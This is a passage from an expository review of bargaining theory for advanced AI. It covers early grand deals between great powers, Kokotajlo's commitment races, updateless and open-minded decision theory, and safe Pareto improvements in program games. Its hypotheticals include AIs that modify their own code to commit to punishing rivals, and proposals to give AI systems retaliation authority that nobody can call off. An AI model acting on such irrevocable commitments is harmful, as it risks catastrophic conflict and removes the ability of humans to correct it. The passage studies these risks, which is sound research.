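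Forethought argues that both sides should want a deal as early as possible, even if one is ahead. Rational parties can't expect their estimate of the odds to move in a particular direction, because they would already have changed it. But a move towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Suppose the US has a 90% chance of winning, and news will either raise this to 99% or lower it to 81%. The surplus will then be either 879 or about 8,256, an average of roughly 4,570, compared with 6,016 today. The side that is ahead may gain by holding out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now. Both can then be better off because they avoid the loss from waiting.

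The example assumes that both sides understand that one of them will win almost everything without a deal, and that they agree about the odds. If each thought its own chance of winning was 95%, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and the two demands together would exceed the 10,000 available. The example also assumes that both sides dislike risk. If each valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 to each side at even odds, and they would have nothing to gain from a deal.

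The arguments for waiting and for early deals can both be right, because the effect of waiting depends on what the parties will learn. Waiting helps when they will learn which agreement suits them, as in the example with the soft and hard rivals, where one bargainer learned which demand to make. It does harm when they will mainly learn which of them is stronger, as they would here, because both sides would learn who was going to win and the winner would no longer need insurance.

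Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal. In one, the parties don't know how large the total will be. Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal chances. Annie cares only about her average, while Bob is risk-averse. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 if resources are plentiful, and Annie agrees to pay him 8 if they are scarce. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount Bob would consider as good as his gamble rises from 31.6 to 35.5.

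The other kind depends on moral questions. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral view is correct, and that resources would do a hundred times as much good if it is. Ben doesn't care whether the view is correct, so he sells her his claim to 50 units if it is, in exchange for 6 units if it isn't. Both expect to gain, and Ava nearly doubles the good she expects to do. They would need someone to judge which view had turned out to be correct, and Forethought suggests that they could agree in advance on an AI system and the exact question to ask it.

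### Making an early deal last

The hardest part is keeping the agreement in force once everyone knows who is ahead. The stronger side would then be better off breaking it, and no higher authority could stop a great power from doing so. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, similarly objects that more powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals.

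The insurance argument therefore supports early deals that neither party can escape alone, but it gives them no reason to forbid changes they both want. Renegotiation can remain possible because the side that would lose from a new division can refuse it, as with an agreed split of the $100.

Forethought proposes several ways to enforce such a deal. The two powers could grow in step, so that neither could win by a single betrayal and each could punish small ones. This would require them to observe each other's capabilities and to care enough about future cooperation. They could build a joint enforcement body run by AI systems, or merge some of their functions so that they depend on each other. Each could also give an AI system the authority to retaliate against a betrayal even when retaliation no longer made sense. Both sides would rather cancel that threat if the time came, so it would also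 have to be one they couldn't call off by agreement. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

A more modest option is a deal that covers only the next 20 years or so, with new talks at the end. Forethought gives the example of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which may have been possible only because it provided for a review after 30 years. But if one side has become stronger by the time of the new talks, it will demand terms that reflect its strength, and the flexibility to renegotiate will have removed much of the protection that the parties wanted from the early deal. Both sides may also race to improve their position before the talks, which could destroy the original agreement.

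Courts could enforce private deals, but they may not enforce promises about income that doesn't exist yet. If governments auction future resources, such as rights to sunlight or stars, people could bet existing wealth held in escrow. If governments instead hand out the resources as a windfall, people would have to promise part of it in advance, and common law generally doesn't recognise such promises.

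The main objection to early deals is that people would make them before they were wise enough. Forethought distinguishes this from the ordinary regret that the loser of a fair bet always feels. The worry is that people will later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. They may have traded away resources without understanding what they could do with them, or acted on a moral view they come to reject. Better-informed people may also take advantage of the rest. For example, in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people soon sold theirs for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

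Forethought's proposed safeguards include a test of whether people understand what they are signing, limits on how they could use the resources they win, and a cap, perhaps 10%, on the share of their future resources they could stake. A cap limits the damage from a bad decision, but also how much insurance anyone can buy. Forethought concludes that allowing some deals with suitable safeguards would be much better than allowing none. It considers agreements between great powers the most promising and the hardest to achieve.

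It also suggests ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or by mistake. Similarly, the parties could agree that a future AI system may void their deal if it finds that they misjudged the terms. This would let them benefit from later understanding without giving either side a general right to withdraw. But whoever loses the bet will have a strong incentive to pass off bad luck as bad judgement. If the AI system can't tell the difference, the clause will release losers from fair deals, and nobody will be able to rely on the insurance.

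## Committing early, before all the possibilities have been thought of

The bargainer choosing between demanding 60 and waiting knew that its rival was either soft or hard, and how likely each was. Suppose it had never thought of hard rivals. It would expect to get 60 whether it committed now or later, so it would see no value in waiting, and even a 1% chance that the rival would move first would persuade it to commit to demanding 60 now. But it would get only 30 on average. A race to commit first gives agents a reason to commit early, when they have had less time to think of such possibilities.

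### Why agents race to bind themselves

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that consequentialists want to make commitments as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. By consequentialists he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a rival who has maliciously arranged things so that giving in is now the best option.

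Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they yield to credible threats themselves. Reputation usually restrains them, because they won't give in to a threat if doing so would invite much more bullying later. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

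Committing "first" means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other gradually and makes choices along the way, based on the commitments it has learned about by then. An agent can therefore lose the chance to commit first just by thinking about its rival. If it works out that its rival is bound to demand $80 of the $100, its best reply is to take $20. Had it bound itself before working this out, the rival might have had to adapt instead. The pressure to commit early is greatest when the agents can follow each other's reasoning, because then neither can bluff.

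Agents also have a reason to learn more before they do anything drastic, and Kokotajlo expects them to take it into account. But he claims that the race makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each would like to stop just before the other does. Similarly, the agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

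### Two ideas of a fair demand

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs try to protect themselves by thinking for a while about game theory and then modifying themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They meet many years later. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold, so they end up locked into all-out war.

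Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy. Each values every unit it can use equally, but the second can use at most 50.

| | First AI gets | Second AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 50 | 50 |
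| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If the first AI follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they claim 116.7 units between them. Each asks only for what it considers fair but sees the other as a bully, and they fight unless they can renegotiate. If they swapped principles, they would claim only 83.3 units and have no reason to fight. The danger is therefore greatest if agents tend to adopt whichever principle favours them.

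Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disasters like this are the default outcome, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. But he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they have become wise, so even capable agents might not avoid a bad outcome that a person can foresee. An AI might be less clever than we are, at least in some relevant respects, when it makes its commitments. Even if it is wiser than we are, it could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

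Another objection is that people seldom make serious threats or fight costly battles, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that the commitment was real. Some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than people. They might also care less about their reputation, if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. People do sometimes carry out brutal threats, especially where there is no government to stop them.

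An AI gullible enough to be persuaded that it must commit before others do might fall for many other bad arguments for acting in a hurry, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

His argument depends on agents giving in whenever that is their best reply. An agent could instead refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose it considers $50 of the $100 fair, and its rival has locked in a demand for $80. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/8, the rival expects slightly less than $50 and gains nothing by committing early. To deter such demands, the agent accepts an expected payoff of about $12.50 instead of the $20 it would get by giving in.

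This works only if the rival foresees the policy before committing and the two agree about what is fair. In the energy example, the second AI would accept the first one's demand for 66.7 just under three quarters of the time. The rest of the time, both would lose everything, even though neither thought it was asking too much. A rival could also use the same tactic, committing itself to punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own.

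*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes a different part of Kokotajlo's argument, the time pressure to commit. The essay concerns artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that are too far apart to communicate and can influence each other only by simulating one another. Each should commit before it reads the other's commitment, but because it chooses when to run the simulation, it can take as long as it likes to decide what to demand.

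Both sides then commit without knowing the other's demand, so their demands may overlap. The essay proposes graded punishments to limit the damage. For example, suppose each side claims 51% of a pie and is willing to leave the other 49%. They take 50% each. Each then destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss triggers a smaller one, until both sides have 47%. The two-point overlap therefore destroys 6% of the pie, but leaves the other 94% intact.

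Without the second part of the punishment, an agent would lose nothing by demanding too much. If it claimed 70%, it would get that from anyone who asked for only 30%, and would still keep 49% when it met someone who asked for 51%. But the punishment becomes severe as the overlap between demands grows. If both sides claimed 55% and would leave each other 45%, they would end up with 35% each. At 60% they would keep 20% each, and at two thirds they would destroy the entire pie. Graded punishment is therefore useful to agents who have already guessed each other's demands fairly well.

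A day after publishing the essay, its author added a note at the top lowering the chance that the solution works to 75%, because an agent might imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced without meaning to. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any rival that committed before that rival could have known about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged those rivals, and it avoids a fight with them. But if agents reason this way, a rival that blindly commits to an extreme demand does well after all, and the race to commit first may return. The author now defends only the narrower claim that graded punishment keeps small overlaps from becoming disasters.

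### What updateless agents gain and lose

Kokotajlo expects the race to push agents towards becoming updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its current information, so becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

The usual illustration is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once you have seen tails, paying loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it still judges its policy by its prior, the probabilities it started with.

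An updateless bargainer holds to its demand when a rival refuses to give in, even though conceding would now be better, because a rival that could predict this would have been more likely to concede. But two such agents can each bind themselves based on little more than a guess that the other will yield. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't actually commit himself to it.

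Updatelessness leaves the basic trade-off in place. An agent that responds to what it learns can adapt to the facts, but a rival can then influence its choices through what it learns. In Chicken, a driver who swerves unless the other does never crashes, but anyone who knows this will drive straight at them. A driver who goes straight regardless of what the other does can't be made to swerve, but will crash into anyone who does the same.

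An agent gains nothing by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, a rival can influence it too, and otherwise the agent is just ignoring the information. In principle, an updateless agent can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so it has no need to avoid information. But no real agent can work out beforehand how to respond to every possible discovery. It has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy, and it may learn something about its rivals while it thinks.

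Greater intelligence does not clearly solve this problem. A superintelligence would know far more game theory than we do, but it would also face far more complicated rivals. It might find that some subjects are nearly always safe to learn about, and avoid most commitment races that way. But agents with different priors could disagree about which subjects those are, and two agents that each start out expecting the other to yield may not learn otherwise until they are already in conflict.

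### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent is uncertain if it has considered the possibilities but doesn't know which is true. It is unaware of a possibility it has never thought of. Someone playing a board game may be uncertain which card an opponent holds, and unaware of a rule that lets the opponent play two cards at once.

Bayesian updating handles only uncertainty among possibilities an agent has already thought of. Suppose an agent is certain that its rival is one of two types, and then discovers that a third is possible. Because it had divided all its probability between the first two, updating leaves the third at zero, however much evidence the agent collects. To take the third type seriously, the agent has to construct a new prior.

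A cautious agent can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which may discourage it from committing too soon. But that probability doesn't determine what the agent should do with an existing commitment once it thinks of a specific new possibility.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that AIs will bind themselves before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities, such as the different attitudes to fairness that other bargainers might hold. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan when it discovers new possibilities, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have had, given everything it is now aware of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. The open-minded agent still doesn't update on what its rival has done.

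### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor. The predictor moves first, foreseeing perfectly how Alice will respond to either move, and chooses the move that is best for itself. Alice gets 0 if she dares (drives on) and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

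If Alice's policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. So Alice has the advantage even though she moves second, as long as she sticks to her policy.

Suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare no matter what Alice's policy is. They may be rational but have unusual preferences, or have bound themselves to some principle of fairness that Alice doesn't share. If Alice knows about both types but can't tell which one she faces, her choice depends on how common the crazy type is.

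| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if 5% are crazy | Average if 20% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If p is the probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth −10p on average and the other policy is worth −1. Alice should therefore dare if p is below 10% and swerve if it is above. This is ordinary uncertainty, and she can work out the best policy in advance.

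Suppose instead that Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She expects to get 0 by always daring, so she commits to that. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought impossible, and she realises that it might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice carries on as if the thought had never occurred to her, and they crash if the predictor is crazy.

An open-minded Alice works out what probability she should have given crazy predictors at the start. If her answer is 20%, she decides that she should have planned to swerve here, and swerves. If her answer is 5%, she dares, as a closed-minded Alice would. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy, and she is certain to crash. She dares anyway because the same policy would have gained her more against normal predictors, which are far more numerous. So open-minded agents sometimes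 keep a commitment even when it turns out badly.

### How a rival can exploit an open mind

A normal predictor can exploit an Alice whose revised prior would be 20%. It foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors for the first time and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the same predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if a rival's best strategy can make the agent aware of something new, after which the policies it considers best do worse against that rival than the policies it favoured before. The agent judges both sets of policies from its new point of view.

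Alice can rationally accept this. By her revised prior, one predictor in five is crazy, so she would lose 2 on average by always daring but loses only 1 by swerving. Swerving loses her 1 against every normal predictor but saves her 9 against every crazy one. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have chosen the same policy, and normal predictors would have taken the same advantage of it.

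She could also stay open-minded but keep her original policy whenever open-mindedness would make her exploitable. In this game she would then always dare, and crash into every crazy predictor she met. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that its revised prior recommends. They prefer to follow the revised prior, because they think the alternative gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

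The outcome then depends on how Alice chooses the revised prior, which the analysis takes as given. In one example, which Macé and colleagues call unrealistic, she gives equal probability to every type she knows of. The probability of crazy predictors would jump from zero to 50% as soon as she thought of them, and any rival could make her swerve by mentioning them. She would do better to consider what kinds of evolution or design produce such predictors, and how often. Another rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged but doesn't determine the probability of the new one. Critics of this rule also point out that discovering a new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones.

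### Learning which prior to use

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues for open-mindedness on more general grounds. UDT is updateless decision theory, the best-known updateless theory. His first example is a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Every week Omega asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. UDT recommends paying forever, but Demski suspects that many people who would pay the first time will feel foolish by the hundredth week.

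His second example is more relevant to bargaining. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where the lizards give large rewards to anyone whose policy is to act on all the evidence they have. The agent then finds itself on Earth. UDT still tells it to refuse Omega's offers, because refusing is part of the policy that the lizards would have rewarded. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what its world is like, but a broad prior includes many strange possibilities. An updateless agent may keep choosing policies that would do well in those possibilities long after it has seen that they are false.

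Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent may ignore a fact for a while but must eventually update on it, so it would eventually stop paying Omega. He doesn't claim that rational agents must meet this condition, and it would put the agent at a disadvantage in some negotiations. A rival that had locked in a demand for $80 would only need to wait until the agent updated on that fact and accepted $20. One of the creators of open-minded updatelessness commented on Demski's essay that, in the original version, the agent revises its prior only when it becomes aware of a new possibility or reflects on how it should set priors. It would not revise its prior just because it saw how the coin landed or saw that a rival had refused.

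Readers of the essay raised doubts about Lizard World. One pointed out that an agent that updates normally could also behave oddly if its prior included a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples, and suggested that a reasonable prior would solve both problems. Another noted that worlds that reward a behaviour may be balanced by worlds that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the case, but he still thinks updateless agents with broad priors would often be guided more by imaginary worlds than by what they know about their own, and that their problem is harder to solve than that of agents that update normally.

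Demski's main argument for revising a prior uses another thought experiment. Suppose we could build an updateless AI with exactly the values we want, and only had to give it a prior. We would want to give it our own, but we don't know precisely what that is. If we had narrowed it down to two candidates and the AI could find out which was right, we would want it to do so and use that one. Demski argues that we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we ought to use.

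A reader objected that an updateless agent would do this anyway, because "find out, then act on the answer" is usually the best policy from the start. Demski agrees that this often works. Suppose an AI doesn't know whether it should value rainbows or puppies, and thinks each equally likely. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies do. The AI can expect 95 if it follows the evidence, but only 50 if it always makes rainbows.

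But suppose each set of values also covers what happens in the universe where the other set is correct. Making rainbows in both universes is then worth 200 if the rainbow values are correct, or 100 on average. Following the evidence is still worth only 95, so the AI ignores it and always makes rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Because of them, an updateless agent can choose not to learn even when learning is easy.

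### Agents whom no information can harm

It would be better to design agents that never lose a bargain by learning something. One proposal is to let an agent learn of its rival's commitment without having to give its best reply. Two such agents playing Chicken would first try to agree on a fair lottery over who swerves, which is worth 0 on average to each under the payoffs in the table at the start. If the rival turns out to have committed to driving on, the agent also drives on with a probability just above 1/11, and otherwise swerves. The rival then averages slightly less than 0, because its gain of 1 when the agent swerves doesn't make up for its loss of 10 when they crash. It would have done better to accept the lottery.

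This removes the agent's reason to fear what it might learn, and gives rivals a reason to think about the agent instead of committing blindly. But if a rival has committed anyway, the agent gets about −1.8 on average, compared with −1 for swerving. It accepts this loss because the policy deters other rivals, so here it is acting updatelessly. An agent that no information could ever harm would have to act this way in every situation, and its policy would then be only as good as its initial prior. The proposal also needs both sides to recognise the same lottery as fair, which the two AIs with different bargaining principles would not.

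A less ambitious approach is to control the order in which an agent thinks, having it study bargaining in general and adopt a sound policy before it considers what any particular rival is likely to do. This might prevent the most careless commitments, but, as with the 2025 proposal, an agent may not be able to think about bargaining for long without forming a good idea of how its rivals will behave.

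### How stable an open mind is

Open-mindedness would be a stable middle position if an agent that adopted it had no reason to become either closed-minded or fully flexible. The objection to any such compromise is that an agent that sometimes updates will regret not having bound itself, and will modify itself to be more updateless. Demski replies that nobody he knows of has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either, and that one with a broad prior would probably see the problem with updatelessness and modify itself too. A reader of his essay adds that an updateless agent may not want its later self to decide the same way, because its later decisions may be correlated with different facts from its present ones.

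Macé and colleagues name three conditions, at least one of which must hold before an open-minded agent would want to close its mind:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that it might otherwise acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.
- Others treat it differently if it is closed-minded, for instance because they can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

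The last condition will often hold in bargaining, since it is Schelling's reason for commitment in another form. How much it matters depends on how well the agent judges new possibilities. Suppose only 2% of the predictors Alice meets are crazy, but when she first thinks of the possibility, she puts the figure at 20%. Normal predictors then dare, and she gets −1 every time, whereas a closed-minded Alice would average −0.2. If 20% really are crazy, the open-minded Alice still gets −1, but the closed-minded one averages −2. So an agent has little reason to close its mind if it trusts its judgement about new possibilities, but it does have a reason if it expects to overreact to them. Even then, it can't easily estimate how often it will meet possibilities it hasn't thought of yet.

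Rivals will also try to influence which possibilities an agent takes seriously. If behaving strangely makes other agents take strange behaviour more seriously, each agent has a reason to commit to something outrageous before the others have settled their priors. Kokotajlo's race to commit would then continue as a race to shape the others' priors. This race would be milder if agents judged well, because a rival could gain only by raising possibilities that the others should have considered from the start.

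Open-mindedness is therefore stable only for agents with good judgement whose rivals can't easily mislead them. It also supports less of the counterclaim than it might seem to. An open-minded agent wants to be able to revise its stance when it discovers a possibility it had overlooked, but it will ignore a rival's refusal as stubbornly as a closed-minded agent would.

Alice could try to be open only to possibilities that she hears about from someone with nothing to gain, such as a person who has kept a record of past games. But in the example, she first thinks of crazy predictors when she sees the other car keep coming, and a normal predictor that wants to frighten her would look exactly the same.

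## Programs that hold their demands but renegotiate the conflict

A bargainer that sticks to its demand will sometimes meet a rival that does the same. It could add an exit clause that withdraws its demand if the two demands turn out to be incompatible, but Schelling warned that a visible loophole weakens a commitment. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may make their demands unconditional for fear of being exploited, and only then discover that the other has done the same.

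The agenda sets out how the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, plans to work on a different remedy. Under this remedy, the bargainers keep their demands but agree to something less destructive than the conflict that would otherwise follow when those demands clash.

### Two programs that clash

Much of this work uses program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player can submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. This is called a program equilibrium, an idea that *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) credits to Tennenholtz (2004).

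Players can read each other's programs and still not know which equilibrium to aim for. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* with their Scheduling Game. Two people, here named Rosa and Tom, each send an AI assistant to agree on a meeting time. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot. The table lists Rosa's payoff first.

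| | Tom's assistant: slot 1 | Tom's assistant: slot 2 | Tom's assistant: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's assistant: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rosa's assistant: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Rosa's assistant: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Rosa thinks that Tom may submit a yielding program, which chooses slot 1 if it reads "always slot 1" and chooses slot 2 otherwise. She can get 3 from this program only by insisting, which means submitting "always slot 1". If Tom submits "always slot 2" instead, she gets nothing by insisting and 1 by giving in. If q is the chance that Tom yields, insisting gives her 3q on average, and no other program gives her more than 1. She should insist if q is above one third.

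If Tom is equally optimistic about Rosa, both insist and they never meet. Each has chosen the best program given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues use it because ordinary equilibrium analysis assumes that players' beliefs are correct, which rules out the mistake they want to study.

### Improvements that need no forecast

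Rosa and Tom could avoid the clash by agreeing beforehand to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each. But if each is 90% sure that the other will yield, each expects 2.7 from insisting and rejects the coin toss. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a similar difficulty, in which whether it is better to let two people play Chicken or to give them $5 each depends on how they would play.

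In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) look for changes that do not depend on such a forecast. In their model, players send representatives whose skill they trust to play a game for them, and by default tell them to play as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players can jointly give different instructions that leave everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

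For example, two parties who might go to war over a territory could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery instead. Each would have the same chance of winning the territory as in a war, but without the destruction. The lottery would take place only if the delegates failed to reach a peaceful deal, so the parties can accept it even if they disagree about how likely war is.

### How a renegotiation program works

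DiGiovanni and colleagues construct SPIs from renegotiation programs, which combine a default program with a renegotiation function, the rule that proposes Pareto improvements. Such a program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up what each side's renegotiation function would put in place of that outcome.
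4. If both functions give the same answer, it plays its part in the new outcome. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

Suppose Rosa's default is "always slot 1", Tom's is "always slot 2", and both functions replace every clash with slot 3. The defaults would clash and both functions give the same replacement, so Rosa and Tom meet in slot 3 and get 1 each. The table compares Rosa's payoffs with and without renegotiation.

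| Tom's program | Rosa insists, without renegotiation | Rosa insists, with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to "always slot 1" | 3 | 3 |
| Always slot 2, never renegotiates | 0 | 0 |
| Always slot 2, proposes a different improvement | 0 | 0 |
| Always slot 2, also proposes slot 3 | 0 | 1 |

Rosa never does worse by renegotiating. Proposition 2 extends this idea to any program game. Whatever program a player was going to use, they would be at least as happy using it as the default of a renegotiation program. Since the benefit may be zero, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that indifferent players choose to renegotiate.

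The first row of the table depends on a further assumption. Tom's yielding program checks for the exact text "always slot 1", but Rosa's renegotiation program contains extra lines. If the check were applied literally, her program would not match, Tom's would choose slot 2, and she would get 0 instead of 3. Proposition 2 therefore assumes that when two programs don't renegotiate, each treats the other as it would treat the other's default. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible because a player has no obvious reason to punish a program for an offer that doesn't affect how it treats that player.

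### Choosing among the improvements

Rosa and Tom both proposed slot 3 as the replacement for a clash, but Rosa might have proposed slot 1 and Tom slot 2. The programs would then have found no match, and the clash would have gone ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it resembles the bargaining problem the players were trying to escape.

A player can reduce the risk by proposing a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. If the two players' sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Suppose Rosa will accept slot 1 or anything no better for either of them than slot 1, including slot 3. If Tom's set includes slot 1, they meet then. If his set contains only slot 2 and anything no better for either of them than slot 2, they can still settle on slot 3, which is in both sets.

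A player who dislikes the shared rule can change their set to get the result another rule would have given, so players don't have to bargain over the rule. Players still have to use the same rule, but choosing one is more like choosing a common programming language than dividing a prize.

But adding an outcome to the set can leave a player worse off. Suppose Rosa and Tom would otherwise have settled on an 80% chance of slot 1 and a 20% chance of no meeting, worth 2.4 to her and 0.8 to him. If Rosa adds slot 3 to her set and Tom's set already includes it, the rule may choose slot 3, since neither outcome is better for both. Rosa would then get only 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each set depend on the other player's program so that Rosa can add an outcome only where it helps her.

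### The guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players who cannot agree on a particular improvement can still be sure of the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player their lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Neither player gets less than 1 in any of these, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each.

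To secure the Pareto meet minimum, each player adds certain fallback outcomes to their set. These outcomes raise the other player's payoff to the minimum if it was lower, and otherwise leave it unchanged. They also give the player who adds them at least the minimum, and possibly much more. For example, if a clash gives Rosa and Tom 0 each and the minimum is 1 each, Rosa adds every available outcome that gives Tom exactly 1 and her between 1 and 3. Tom does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome they both add gives them 1 each, so the programs can settle on it even though neither player proposed it as a compromise.

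With Rosa's additions, Tom gains nothing by refusing slot 1, since his payoff is 1 whether he accepts it or falls back. If she also offered the coin toss as a fallback, he could get 2 by refusing, so he would have a reason to leave slot 1 out of his set.

Under certain assumptions, players always weakly prefer to add these fallbacks to whatever program they would otherwise use (Theorem 3). If all of them do, each gets at least the Pareto meet minimum. One assumption is that giving the shared rule extra outcomes to choose from, all of which both players like at least as much as the one it would have chosen, leaves neither player worse off. The others concern what players believe about their opponents.

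The value of the guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, each driver's worst efficient outcome is −1, from swerving while the other drives on. The guarantee gives each driver at least that, instead of the −10 from a crash. But when two people divide $100, giving everything to one of them is efficient, so each person's worst efficient payoff is zero, the same as if talks broke down. The theorem protects bargainers from conflicts worse than complete surrender, but not from losing a deal.

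In an appendix, DiGiovanni and colleagues let the programs renegotiate repeatedly, with each round starting from the result of the last. They show in Proposition 5 that even if the players make some progress in every round, they may still end up only slightly above the Pareto meet minimum.

Suppose there are ten rounds, and Rosa raises her limit on Tom's payoff by 0.01 in each. She expects him to be much more generous, leaving her with 2.90 and him with 1.10. If Tom reasons in the same way, both finish with 1.10, although a coin toss would have given them 2 each. Each is still waiting for the other to give in, but now over how to share the gains from avoiding the clash.

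### Whether the other side will bargain harder

A player might still refuse to renegotiate for fear that opponents would exploit its willingness to do so. Theorem 3 rules this out by assuming that opponents won't respond to a player's added fallbacks by withdrawing outcomes the player would have preferred. The argument for this assumption is that a player can offer a fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it. An opponent who bargained harder would lose the fallback, so it would have no reason to do this.

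DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published program doesn't work this way, and credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out the problem. The program offers the fallback to anyone who uses the same general kind of program, however hard they bargain. Suppose Tom would have proposed the coin toss, worth 2 to him, and was confident that Rosa would accept. He is also considering holding out for slot 2 against everyone who offers a fallback, and thinks Rosa would give way 60% of the time.

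Without a fallback, holding out is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to Tom, so he prefers the coin toss. If Rosa's program always offers him slot 3 when they fail to agree, holding out is worth 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2. He therefore withdraws the coin toss, and Rosa gets 1 instead of 2. If he would lose the fallback by holding out, he would go back to the coin toss. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional in this way should be straightforward, but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

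A conditional offer might not be enough if players respond to crude information about each other. An agent may worry that basing its demands on every detail of others' programs would let them exploit it. It might then check only whether an opponent uses SPIs at all, and demand more from everyone who does. In that case, renegotiating would worsen a player's bargaining position even if the player's own program gave opponents no reason to demand more.

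### Keeping the original demand

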